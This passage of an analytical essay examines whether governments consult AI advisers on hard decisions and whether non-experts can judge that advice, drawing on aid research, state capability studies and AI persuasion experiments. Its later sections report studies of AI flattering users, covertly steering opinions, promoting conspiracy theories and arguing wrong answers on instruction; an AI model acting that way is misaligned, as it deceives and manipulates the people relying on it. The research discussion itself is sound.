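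Angus Deaton, who won the 2015 Nobel prize in economics, made the point in his book *The Great Escape*, citing Bauer. In a passage the Cato Institute quotes, he says a country with the conditions for development doesn't need aid, and aid to a country without them is useless, or harmful if it keeps the bad conditions going. He explained the harm in *Angus Deaton makes the case against aid (and you get to vote)* (2014). A government funded by taxes has to give people something in return, but one funded by aid can ignore them, and may profit from keeping them poor because their poverty attracts donors.

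Both men were more moderate than the paradox suggests. Bauer accepted that aid could promote development, though he thought its contribution was marginal at best. Deaton had no doubt that many individual projects were good, and he strongly supported spending aid on international public goods. The paradox also has the same logical gap as Socrates's version of Meno's puzzle. It covers countries where the conditions for development are present and countries where they are hostile, but it leaves out the many countries where they are mixed, such as those with a decent health ministry and a corrupt customs service.

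Burnside and Dollar (1997), in *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, tested how aid affects growth across that whole range. They followed 56 developing countries through six four-year periods from 1970 to 1993 and scored each country's policies on its budget balance, inflation and openness to trade. They estimated that aid did nothing for growth in a country with average policies. Countries with good policies and a lot of aid (3 to 7% of national income) grew very fast, faster than the other factors in the analysis could explain. The version published in 2000 reported the same pattern, and aid agencies took it as a reason to send money to well-run countries.

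They also asked whether aid improved policy, which matters more for the circularity objection, and found no systematic effect. Ghana's policies improved as its aid increased, but Zambia's got steadily worse from 1970 to 1993 while its aid kept rising. If both results are right, aid helped only where there was already some competence, and it didn't create more. This is about as close as the objection comes to a real-world test. But Burnside and Dollar also found that donors often gave aid for their own strategic reasons, so much of it was never meant to improve policy.

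The first result was fragile. In *New Data, New Doubts*, Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2003) kept the same method but added data, expanding the sample from 275 observations in 56 countries to 356 in 62 and extending the period to 1997. The dispute is over the coefficient on aid multiplied by policy. A value of 0.19 means that, for each extra point on the policy index, additional aid worth 1% of national income goes with 0.19 percentage points more growth a year. The t-statistic measures how clearly the estimate differs from zero, and economists usually want a value of about 2 or more. The figures below leave out a few extreme observations.

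| Data | Coefficient | t-statistic | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnside and Dollar's original | 0.19 | 2.61 | 270 |
| New data, same countries, 1970–93 | 0.34 | 2.41 | 268 |
| New data, same countries, 1970–97 | 0.30 | 1.96 | 310 |
| New data, all countries, 1970–93 | −0.08 | −0.65 | 291 |
| New data, all countries, 1970–97 | −0.15 | −1.09 | 345 |

The extra years made little difference to the estimate. The extra countries mattered far more, and 23 additional observations were enough to change it from 0.34 to −0.08. A result that so few observations can reverse is a poor basis for deciding who should get aid. Easterly (2003), in *Can Foreign Aid Buy Growth?*, adds that the result fails under other reasonable definitions of aid, policy or growth.

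The original finding had been the best evidence that aid works in well-run countries and is wasted on badly run ones, so aid optimists and people who believe the paradox both lost their best evidence. Easterly and colleagues said they weren't arguing that aid is ineffective. They noted that this literature often has more plausible ways to set up the analysis than it has data points, which is a good reason to doubt that country averages will ever settle the question.

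Later exchanges haven't settled it either. Deaton pointed out in 2014 that countries receiving more aid relative to their income tend to grow more slowly, though he accepted for the sake of argument that donors may send more to countries in trouble. Martin Ravallion, replying in *On the role of aid in The great escape* (2014), argued that aid can do good where a government cares about poverty, and that long-term support for institutions can help fragile states escape poverty traps. Mobarak, in *The Nobel Prize in Economics and the Dangers of Foreign Aid*, objected that Deaton's claim about aid corrupting politics rests largely on anecdotes. Only Ravallion's point bears on circularity, because it treats help as a way to build competence, though it also requires donors to stay for a long time.

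### Countries that stay stuck

The growth studies measured whether countries got richer. Other researchers have looked directly at whether governments can carry out what they have decided to do, which is the last of the three stages of uptake. One experiment comes close to isolating that stage, because all the governments in it had agreed in writing to the same good policy. Chong and colleagues mailed ten letters with false addresses to each of the 159 countries that had signed a convention requiring them to return such letters within 30 days. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within 90 days, while 25 countries, including Egypt, Ghana and Honduras, returned none in that time.

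Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016), in *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, retell this experiment to show that many states lack the ability to implement policies. They scored 102 developing countries from 0 to 10 by averaging three sets of ratings, with Somalia typically at the bottom and Singapore at the top. Only eight scored above 6.5, their threshold for strong. They rated 49 as weak or very weak, and 36 of those had been getting worse since 1996. Bangladesh, at 3.26 and gaining about 0.013 points a year, would need 244 years to become strong, which they present as arithmetic and not as a forecast.

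Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews made similar calculations from history in an earlier paper, *Capability Traps?* (2010). They assumed that Haiti had Somalia's present level of capability when it became independent in 1804, and worked out its pace of progress since then. At that pace, Haiti would reach Singapore's level in 583 to 4,080 years, depending on the rating used. If Haiti started from a higher level, the assumption overstates its progress.

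They call this a *capability trap*, meaning only that nothing pushes strongly towards improvement, not that there is a competence threshold like the one in the toy model. There isn't much sign of a threshold in the 2016 figures either. With a threshold between the weak and middling countries, most of the weak should be declining and most of the middling improving. But 31 of the 45 middling countries were declining, including India and China during years of rapid economic growth, as were 26 of the 32 weak countries and 10 of the 17 very weak ones. Each country could have its own threshold, and the ratings are rough (one of them measures countries only relative to each other). Even so, moderate competence doesn't seem to have led to much self-reinforcing improvement.

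Pritchett and colleagues explain this partly by *isomorphic mimicry*, a term from sociology for copying a successful organisation's outward form without its ability to do the job. Mozambique adopted modern budget laws and a state-of-the-art information system, and on paper its public finances compared well with almost all of Africa's. Assessors gave it an average grade of B for its rules and C for what officials did with them. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. In India, a national programme brought new classrooms, more teachers and more training, and enrolment rose. But surveyors who visited rural schools in 1996 had found 48% of teachers absent, and preliminary figures from their return in 2008 showed the same rate.

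Mimicry persists because donors and voters can see a new law more easily than better teaching, so an organisation can keep its funding by producing laws. The other danger is *premature load bearing*, giving a weak organisation so much to do that it loses some of the ability it had. Rousseau made much the same complaint about Peter the Great.

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012), in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, recommend starting small, with a particular local problem instead of an imported solution. The people involved try something, see whether it helped, and change it, and their superiors give them room to experiment. This is a fairly pure form of bootstrapping. An office can start without being competent in general, but it needs a problem it wants to solve, a way to tell whether things improved, and a boss who will tolerate a failed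 attempt. Andrews and colleagues maintain that single organisations can improve this way even in badly governed countries. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 while struggling to deliver basic schooling and water, which suggests that competence can at least vary widely between organisations in the same country.

### Vaccinating and teaching

Some tasks need much more competence than others. In *Solutions When the Solution is the Problem*, Pritchett and Woolcock (2004) distinguish two features that make public services hard to run. A task is *discretionary* if it requires judgment that nobody can write down in advance, and *transaction-intensive* if it requires many separate dealings with people.

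Vaccination takes millions of interactions but little judgment, because nearly every child should get the same dose on the same schedule. A government can copy the whole programme from abroad and check it by counting doses. Setting interest rates takes a lot of judgment, but a small committee can do it. Teaching and policing require both many interactions and a lot of judgment. Thousands of teachers decide all day which child has misunderstood what, and no ministry can see whether they are doing it well. Pritchett and colleagues think that copying a foreign model is not reform for services like these, which are hard to control from the centre.

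This makes the aid paradox look too general. A vaccine can help a child in a badly governed country before the courts improve, provided somebody can deliver it. Outside help is much less likely to work if it has to change what thousands of officials do when nobody is watching.

### What carries over to AI advice

Some of the case against aid concerns money and doesn't apply to advice. Officials can't embezzle advice, and receiving it doesn't make a government less dependent on taxpayers. Deaton's worry applies more to AI that does the government's work. A government that could collect revenue and run its services with AI systems would need its citizens' cooperation less, as a government funded by aid or oil does.

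Bauer's claim that well-governed countries don't need help also applies poorly to AI. Those countries could borrow capital from a bank, but hardly anyone has the experience to teach them how to replace forty thousand officials with AI. Good advice could therefore help a competent government a lot, even if an incompetent one would waste it.

AI advice is also cheap, which weakens the main argument for rationing. Burnside and Dollar wanted donors to favour well-run countries because money spent in one place wasn't available for another. When one more answer costs almost nothing, it makes sense to offer advice everywhere, including to governments that will use very little of it. But a lower price doesn't make advice easier to act on, and the post offices that returned no letters already had the instructions they needed. AI probably also makes mimicry easier, because a ministry that wants to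 look reformed can have it draft a budget law or a disaster plan to the best international standard in an afternoon.

An AI adviser can stay with the same office, which human advisers often don't. Pritchett and colleagues describe a World Bank policy of moving staff to another sector or country after three to seven years, on the assumption that their skills would transfer. An AI system could help one district office through each round of trying and revising an approach, and gradually learn how that office works. To do so, it would need access to information about what happens in practice. In Mozambique, the budget documents were exemplary, but what officials then did with the money was largely hidden.

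The biggest difference is that AI can do some of the work itself. Assessing benefit claims takes judgment and happens millions of times a year, so until recently a government needed thousands of capable employees to do it well. If an AI system has good enough judgment, the government can copy it into every office, and the task becomes more like vaccination. No aid programme could offer that. A government with few skilled staff could then provide services that used to require many, and would largely avoid the problem of uptake for those services.

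It wouldn't work everywhere, since someone still has to carry the letters. A land-titling project in Cambodia issued more than a million titles but ended in 2009 amid protests, because people disputed who should own what and stood to gain or lose power from the answers. Software could have printed the titles faster, but it wouldn't have settled those disputes. A ministry that runs on a contractor's AI system may also provide an excellent service without gaining any capability of its own, which is the same problem the minister has in year fifteen.

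Her own decision is more like setting an interest rate than like teaching. It takes a great deal of judgment, but a few people can make it in one meeting, and keeping the officers requires no new programme that a weak bureaucracy could bungle. Many of the large decisions about AI, such as whether to release a system or sign a treaty, are similar. For these decisions, Machiavelli's question of whether a ruler can use good counsel matters more than the record of failed schools and post offices, which is a better guide to ordinary public services.

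## Do decision-makers ask AI about the questions that matter?

Giving a government an AI system doesn't mean that anyone will consult it about a hard decision. The minister's whole department may have access to one, and her staff may use it every day to summarise meetings and draft letters, without anyone asking it what happens in year fifteen. Only questions like that count as asking in the formula for uptake. Most official figures describe access and routine work instead.

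### What governments use AI for

US federal agencies publish lists of the ways they use AI. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the lists contained 3,611 uses in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69% because it starts from a higher 2024 total of about 2,130. Clearer reporting rules probably explain part of the rise, and FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reports that NASA alone listed 425 uses, roughly 2,260% more than before. The number at 11 agencies had already nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by GAO, Congress's auditor.

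Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the 3,611 listed uses, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were at the pilot stage or earlier. Some of the listed uses are serious, including 17 at the Social Security Administration that help deliver services or process benefits. Others are routine. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) consists of off-the-shelf software for jobs such as transcribing meetings, sorting email and writing first drafts.

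Agencies also have to flag "high-impact" uses, which made up 12.3% of the 2025 total. The label applies only where the AI output is the principal basis for an outcome, so it can exclude a system that advises an official who then decides for herself. Brookings found that 32 uses, some of them in law enforcement, had lost their high-risk label since 2024. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. So the 12.3% figure doesn't measure how often officials consult AI about difficult choices.

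British evidence comes mostly from trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and Teams. In the largest, 20,000 civil servants used it to draft documents, summarise long emails, update records and prepare reports, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work*. They reported saving 26 minutes a day on average, though the trial had no comparison group.

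The nearest real equivalent to the minister's department is the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs much of Britain's benefits system. DWP (2026) compared 1,716 head-office staff who had Copilot with 2,535 who didn't, and estimated that it saved users 19 minutes a day. Staff mainly used it to summarise documents and meetings, draft emails and search for internal information. Some said they spent the extra time on strategic planning or supporting senior leaders, so big decisions may have benefited indirectly. But the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and staff estimated their own savings. Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports time savings but no improvement in productivity at the Department for Business and Trade, which gave out 1,000 licences.

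None of these sources shows what share of AI use is advice on decisions. A list of systems doesn't record what people asked them, and the British trials mostly measured how much faster staff did routine work. Staff mainly describe drafting, summarising and searching. Officials may well seek advice too, since no inventory would record a minister trying out an argument on a chatbot, and a request for a first draft of a briefing can easily turn into a request for a view. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that members of the public increasingly ask AI about jobs, friendships and relationships. Still, these official records give little sign that AI advice was regularly shaping large public decisions in 2025.

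### Why the tools arrive late

Part of the explanation is that governments struggle to get good AI tools at all. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, describes the US federal government as falling behind private companies in AI adoption and expects the gap to grow. Procurement is slow and convoluted. Brookings adds that agencies begin budgeting a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so they must guess what AI will be able to do by then.

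A company that wants to sell cloud software to the federal government may also need a security authorisation called FedRAMP, which is slow and fairly expensive to get. The agency that manages much of the government's purchasing reportedly wanted Cursor, a popular AI code editor, but chose another product because Cursor's maker had no plans to seek authorisation soon.

Data rules cause more trouble for AI than for most earlier software, because an assistant needs access to records before it can say anything specific about them. Government records are often sensitive, different offices manage them under different rules, and some exist only on paper. Vaintrob cites a Wired report on a proposed tool for navigating one agency's main portal. Staff would have had to map and describe every database by hand, which could take years, even though the project looked small.

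Training and incentives also matter. Most Copilot users at DWP taught themselves by trial and error, with help from colleagues and online guides. In the US, fewer than 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs that the government has advertised since 2016 mention AI skills. Officials also get little reward for the risk of trying something new. Several federal technologists told Brookings that their pilots had succeeded because a supervisor explicitly allowed them to experiment.

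These obstacles are a small version of the circularity objection, since a government that is bad at buying software will be bad at buying software that could improve it. Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because organisations that use AI well gain money and experience, which make the next step easier. But the missing competence is fairly ordinary. An agency can accept another agency's security approval, or borrow a few engineers, without being wise about the long run.

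Vaintrob doesn't recommend simply hurrying, because careless adoption could give suppliers too much influence or put unsafe systems in important places. Waiting can also lead to careless adoption, because an agency that puts off AI for years and then automates in a crisis will have less time for testing and fewer staff who understand what they are buying.

The minister could avoid most of this by asking a public chatbot on her own phone. She would have to leave out her department's confidential figures, so the answer might be too general to change her mind.

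### Not wanting to know

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue against leaving every problem except alignment for superintelligent AI to solve later. They expect some problems to arrive before AI can help with them, and they worry that procurement rules and privacy concerns will keep political leaders from having access to AI at key moments. They also concede that leaders "might expect to dislike superintelligent advice even if it's correct", and so might follow only the advice that appeals to their intuitions. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, but to a significant extent choose advisers for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity.

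The source gives no figures for its claim that ministers often prefer a loyal friend to an impartial expert, though few people who follow politics will find it surprising. The claim counts against the hope that better advice will create its own demand. Ministers have long had access to impartial experts, so if the claim is true, a shortage of expertise wasn't what held them back.

Loyalty may be the easier problem, since an intent-aligned AI system could be the loyal expert that Machiavelli thought no prince would find. A leader's taste for ideological agreement is harder to satisfy without losing the value of the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some AI advisers could be sycophantic, confirming what the user already thinks, while others could press her to question it. A leader who wants agreement will be able to pick a system that provides it.

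An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that people are often willing to consult an AI adviser that disagrees with them. The experiment gave 121 people in the US and Britain eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. The researchers used a questionnaire about each person's values to build three AI advisers. The first used the person's own values to argue for the option those values seemed to favour. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared about less. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the third 40% of the time, about 8 percentage points more often than the first.

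This may help with the minister, because an adviser could present year fifteen as a threat to something she already cares about, such as a state that can govern itself, and she might be more willing to hear about it. But the researchers inferred which option people favoured from a questionnaire, so some participants may not have felt contradicted, and none had a career that depended on the answer. The preference for the dissenting adviser also weakened when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks.

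### What Brazilian mayors did

Much better evidence about real officials comes from Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with a total of 2,150 municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy*. Brazilian mayors are good subjects because voters elect them directly and they have real power over local schools, health services and taxes.

The first experiment involved 764 officials from 579 municipalities, about half of them mayors. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in his or her own municipality. The researchers then handed out 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and officials could offer some of these tickets to learn what a real trial of such a programme had found. A computer drew the price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid the price and saw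 the result. Under this procedure, nobody gains by offering more or less than the information is worth to them. (The price was usually zero, so that nearly everyone saw a result.)

On average, officials offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth about US$36 by the researchers' rough conversion, and 99% offered something. They offered about 9% more for studies with large samples.

After seeing a study's result, the average official moved about a third of the way from their original estimate to the study's figure. Someone who had expected an effect of 0.4 and read about one of 0.1 would typically end up near 0.3. But about 28% of officials didn't change their estimate at all, and 15% moved it in the wrong direction. Rounding may explain some of this, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials, on average, gave more weight to findings that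 confirmed what they already thought.

The second experiment measured what municipalities did. It covered 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were due at a national convention in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap policy that had raised tax payments in several trials. Of those invited, 37.9% came, although they could have networked or attended other sessions instead. When surveyors telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 31.7% of those in the group without invitations were using reminders. The researchers estimate that a mayor's attendance raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

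These numbers allow a rough estimate of uptake for one piece of good advice. Without the session, about 68% of municipalities wouldn't have used reminders. If the mayors who attended were typical in this respect, the session changed policy in about 15% of the attending municipalities that wouldn't otherwise have used them (10.3 divided by 68.3). Multiplying that by the 37.9% who came gives an uptake of nearly 6%. This seems low for advice that was cheap to follow, likely to bring in money and politically harmless, but it is clearly above the zero uptake that a strict circle would require.

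More competent officials probably do ask more. Mayors with a degree were 15 percentage points more likely to attend than those without, and younger mayors were 7 points more likely than older ones. In the first experiment, the officials who offered most for research on children's programmes were those who had already run one. But mayors of poor municipalities were as likely to attend as mayors of rich ones, and mayors who couldn't stand for re-election were as likely to attend as those who could. These results don't show the sharp drop in asking among the least competent officials that a competence trap would need, although the least interested mayors may never have travelled to the convention.

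In both experiments, the researchers brought the information to the officials. Hjort and colleagues suggest that mayors who value research hadn't already found it because unfamiliar sources, foreign languages and academic writing put them off. AI largely removes these barriers. A mayor can now ask in Portuguese whether reminder letters work and get a plain answer in seconds, which supports the optimists' case. But the mayor still has to think of asking. At the convention, the researchers chose the topic after consulting 60 mayors about their priorities, and an association that mayors trusted sent the invitation, whereas nobody has arranged for the minister to consider year fifteen.

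### Advice that nobody requested

An adviser that raised the question unprompted would remove much of this difficulty, and in the toy model it sharply lowered the competence threshold. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes several tools that would partly do this, and argues that basic versions are already feasible or soon will be.

An automated briefing starts with a broad request from the user. The system asks her a few questions, reads her email and files, looks for similar past cases and works out who stands to gain or lose. It then writes a short brief on the main options and their risks over different timescales. She has to ask for something, but it needn't be the right question. If a minister asks how to finish a changeover before the election, the brief should still list the loss of experienced officers among the main tradeoffs.

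A "guardian angel" would run in the background of her email, documents and calendar and, without being asked, alert her when she seemed about to do something she might seriously regret. Depending on how bad the problem looked, it might show a small visual cue, ask a question, give a full warning or, if she had agreed, notify somebody she trusts. It could warn her just as she opened the redundancy notices to sign them. Forethought expects people to find such a system annoying until it is very reliable.

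Another proposal, in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), is "community notes for everything", which would attach context to misleading claims wherever people read them, if a large share of readers found it helpful. The idea extends a feature of the social network X. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this feature works better than earlier fact-checking partly because readers see the explanation without having to look for it. If the minister announced that replacing her officers would save a billion a year, a note might add that the figure leaves out what it would cost to hire them back. Journalists and opposition politicians would also see the note without having asked for it.

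Somebody still has to choose these tools, pay for them and keep them running. Forethought wants to build them, but accepts that many people won't care enough to seek them out. It also says that the people who would gain most from a related tool, an AI coach that helps people examine their own thinking, may be among the least likely to use it. It is especially worried about decision-makers in governments and AI labs. This concern is very close to the circularity objection.

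The difficulty is smaller than it was, however, because the minister only has to decide once to install a tool, instead of staying alert enough to ask the right question every time. She could make that decision in a quiet month, before there is any bad news to avoid. Or her predecessor might have installed the tool, parliament might require it, or a supplier might add warnings to an assistant that her staff already like. Half of the Copilot users at DWP said they had been extremely interested in getting a licence when they first heard of it, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. People want to keep a tool that writes their emails, and if the warnings come in the same product, they will probably keep those as well.

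Decision-makers may not keep AI guardian angels switched on. Even if one correctly warns a minister about a problem fifteen years away, she will find the warnings a nuisance every week until the election, and a supplier who wants the contract renewed has a reason to tone them down. She can't so easily switch off notes on her public claims, but those notes respond to what people say, so a risk that nobody mentions may never get one.

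MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to settle the character of AI advisers early, through model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their systems should behave. A developer could have an assistant mention a serious long-term risk once, plainly, by default, even when the user has asked about something else. Thousands of officials would then hear about risks they hadn't thought to ask about. As with the repair that Steven considered, developers would have to supply the good judgment, and do so before their customers started asking for fewer warnings.

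## Can people without expertise tell good advice from bad?

Suppose the minister does ask about year fifteen. Her own adviser tells her to keep the officers, the contractor's AI system tells her to let them go, and she can't assess the reasons either gives. Machiavelli thought an unwise prince could not resolve conflicting advice from his counsellors. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined the problem more carefully, asking whether a novice, while remaining a novice, can have good grounds for trusting one supposed expert over another. He traced the question to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

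Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* for a person who can't find out whether it is true, and *exoteric* for a person who can. The minister can check how many officers she employs, but she can't check a claim about how quickly a department forgets how to do a job, or whether that claim supports her adviser's conclusion. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric for people without the expertise.

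A person without expertise can still look for evidence about the experts themselves. Goldman lists five kinds: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, their ratings and credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record. He was writing about human experts, and some of these are much weaker evidence when the expert is an AI system.

### How much a good argument proves

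A novice who can't judge an argument directly may still learn something by watching experts debate. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is a reasonable but inconclusive sign that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. An AI system can nearly always produce some reply immediately, so both of the minister's advisers will probably answer every objection quickly.

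*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such fluency can be. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved participants 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

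The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against AI. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners hardly noticed when claims were false, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

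People may also test an AI adviser less than they would test a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, though an AI system wrote the replies in both cases. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI system's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Not arguing is a mistake for a novice even if the AI never changes its mind, because arguing back is one of the few ways to find out whether an adviser can answer an objection.

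These effects may not last, and they may be much weaker outside experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose. After eight weeks it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI is persuading people in the real world on nearly the scale the experiments suggest.

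This is fairly reassuring about voters, who can ignore a chatbot that brings up tax policy. The minister's position is more like that of someone in the open conversation. She has asked for advice, is paying attention, and will sign the redundancy notices before the effect has had time to fade.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

The most encouraging evidence comes from a study of people who believe conspiracy theories, a group with a reputation for ignoring evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that talking to an AI system reduced participants' belief, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

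Later experiments suggest that the AI's persuasive effect comes mostly from facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without any instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version did. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. Only the version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did clearly worse.

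*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extended the result to events so recent that there was no large body of evidence against the theories. People who had discussed the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump with the AI were also less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second. The evidence for this carry-over is much weaker than the evidence for the main effect. If it holds up, it matters for the circularity objection, because good advice on one question would make people better judges of the next.

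Unfortunately, AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI system argue for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

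Participants also liked the misleading AI better, rating its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them. This is close to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. The preference for agreement isn't universal, since many people in Park and colleagues' experiment chose to consult an adviser who disagreed with them. But novices who judge advisers by how helpful they seem will tend to favour those who flatter them.

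The truth had some advantages. When the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them stayed roughly the same.

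So the people who build and instruct an AI system can give the truth an advantage that listeners don't. That helps the minister if her adviser is honest, as an intent-aligned system should be when it works for someone who wants the truth. But she can't tell from the conversation alone which of the two systems is the honest one.

### Agreement, credentials and motives

Asking more advisers and going with the majority may not help someone without expertise. Goldman uses probability theory to argue that a guru with a thousand slavish followers is still only one source of evidence.

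Suppose the minister thinks there is an even chance that the changeover is a mistake. Her adviser would warn her with probability 0.8 if it were a mistake and 0.2 if it weren't. A warning then multiplies the odds of a mistake by 0.8/0.2, which is 4, and raises the probability from 50% to 80%. If a second adviser is equally reliable and reaches the same view independently, the odds rise by another factor of 4 and the probability reaches about 94%. If the second adviser isn't independent, the multiplier is instead

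P(second warns | first warns, mistake) / P(second warns | first warns, no mistake)

An exact copy of the first adviser repeats every warning, right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and its warning adds nothing. An adviser that follows the first only some of the time also adds nothing if it is as likely to follow a wrong warning as a right one.

Asking the same AI system in ten separate conversations therefore provides little more evidence than asking it once. Systems from different companies are more independent, but they were probably trained on much of the same text and may share some mistakes. If a second system would repeat a correct warning 95% of the time and an incorrect one 70% of the time, its agreement should raise the minister's confidence in the warning only from 80% to about 84%.

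This creates a problem for Goldhaber, who wants AI advisers to share methods of reasoning so that people and governments can trust one another's advisers. Shared methods may well help rival governments coordinate, but the more alike their advisers reason, the less anyone learns when those advisers agree.

Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats a degree or licence as a record that other experts approved of someone. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are test scores and independent evaluations, but the minister then has to decide which evaluators to trust. Goldhaber expects many groups to advertise their AI as truthful, and worries that it may be too hard to tell which systems are.

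Motives are often easier for a novice to check. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The minister needs no technical knowledge to see that the contractor makes money if the officers go, so she should discount its system's advice.

Her own adviser has no career to protect, but the company that built it has commercial interests. Goldhaber points out that AI companies have a strong incentive to steer advice subtly away from concern about catastrophic risks. If every available system comes from a company with the same incentive, comparing systems won't reveal the bias. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is particularly hard for outsiders to detect.

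Disclosure seems to help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covered 60 British policy issues and found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its influence on all of them, by an estimated 2 points or more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning beforehand also gives some protection. Without such help, people are poor at working out an AI system's motives. In one of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instructed an assistant to argue for wrong answers. Participants noticed that it was often wrong, but thought honest error was about as likely as deliberate deception.

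### Keeping score

Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can use it because some statements that only experts can judge when they are made ("esoteric" statements) can later be checked by anyone (they become "exoteric"). Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it is working again. If an expert keeps getting such things right, and there were too many possible answers for lucky guesses, a novice can conclude that the expert knows something, without learning what it is.

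Mathematics is the clearest case in which people without expertise can tell good answers from bad. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. Someone who couldn't follow a page of the proof can still know, without trusting the AI system, that it proves the theorem she cares about, as long as that theorem was stated correctly in the formal language.

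Forecasts take longer to check, but they cover more of what governments need to know. The adviser gives a probability in advance, and a common way to score it is to square its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the adviser with the lowest average score is the best forecaster. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that some people, known as "superforecasters", consistently beat their peers in prediction tournaments.

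An adviser's track record has to be fairly long to be useful. By the usual statistical standards, each adviser would have to answer about 350 independent yes-or-no questions before we could tell one who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. A human adviser might take a career to answer that many, while an AI system can do it in an afternoon. The questions should be about future events, since the system may have read the answers to questions about past ones. It also helps if the supplier doesn't replace the system before the results come in, because the record would then be for the old system and not the one in use.

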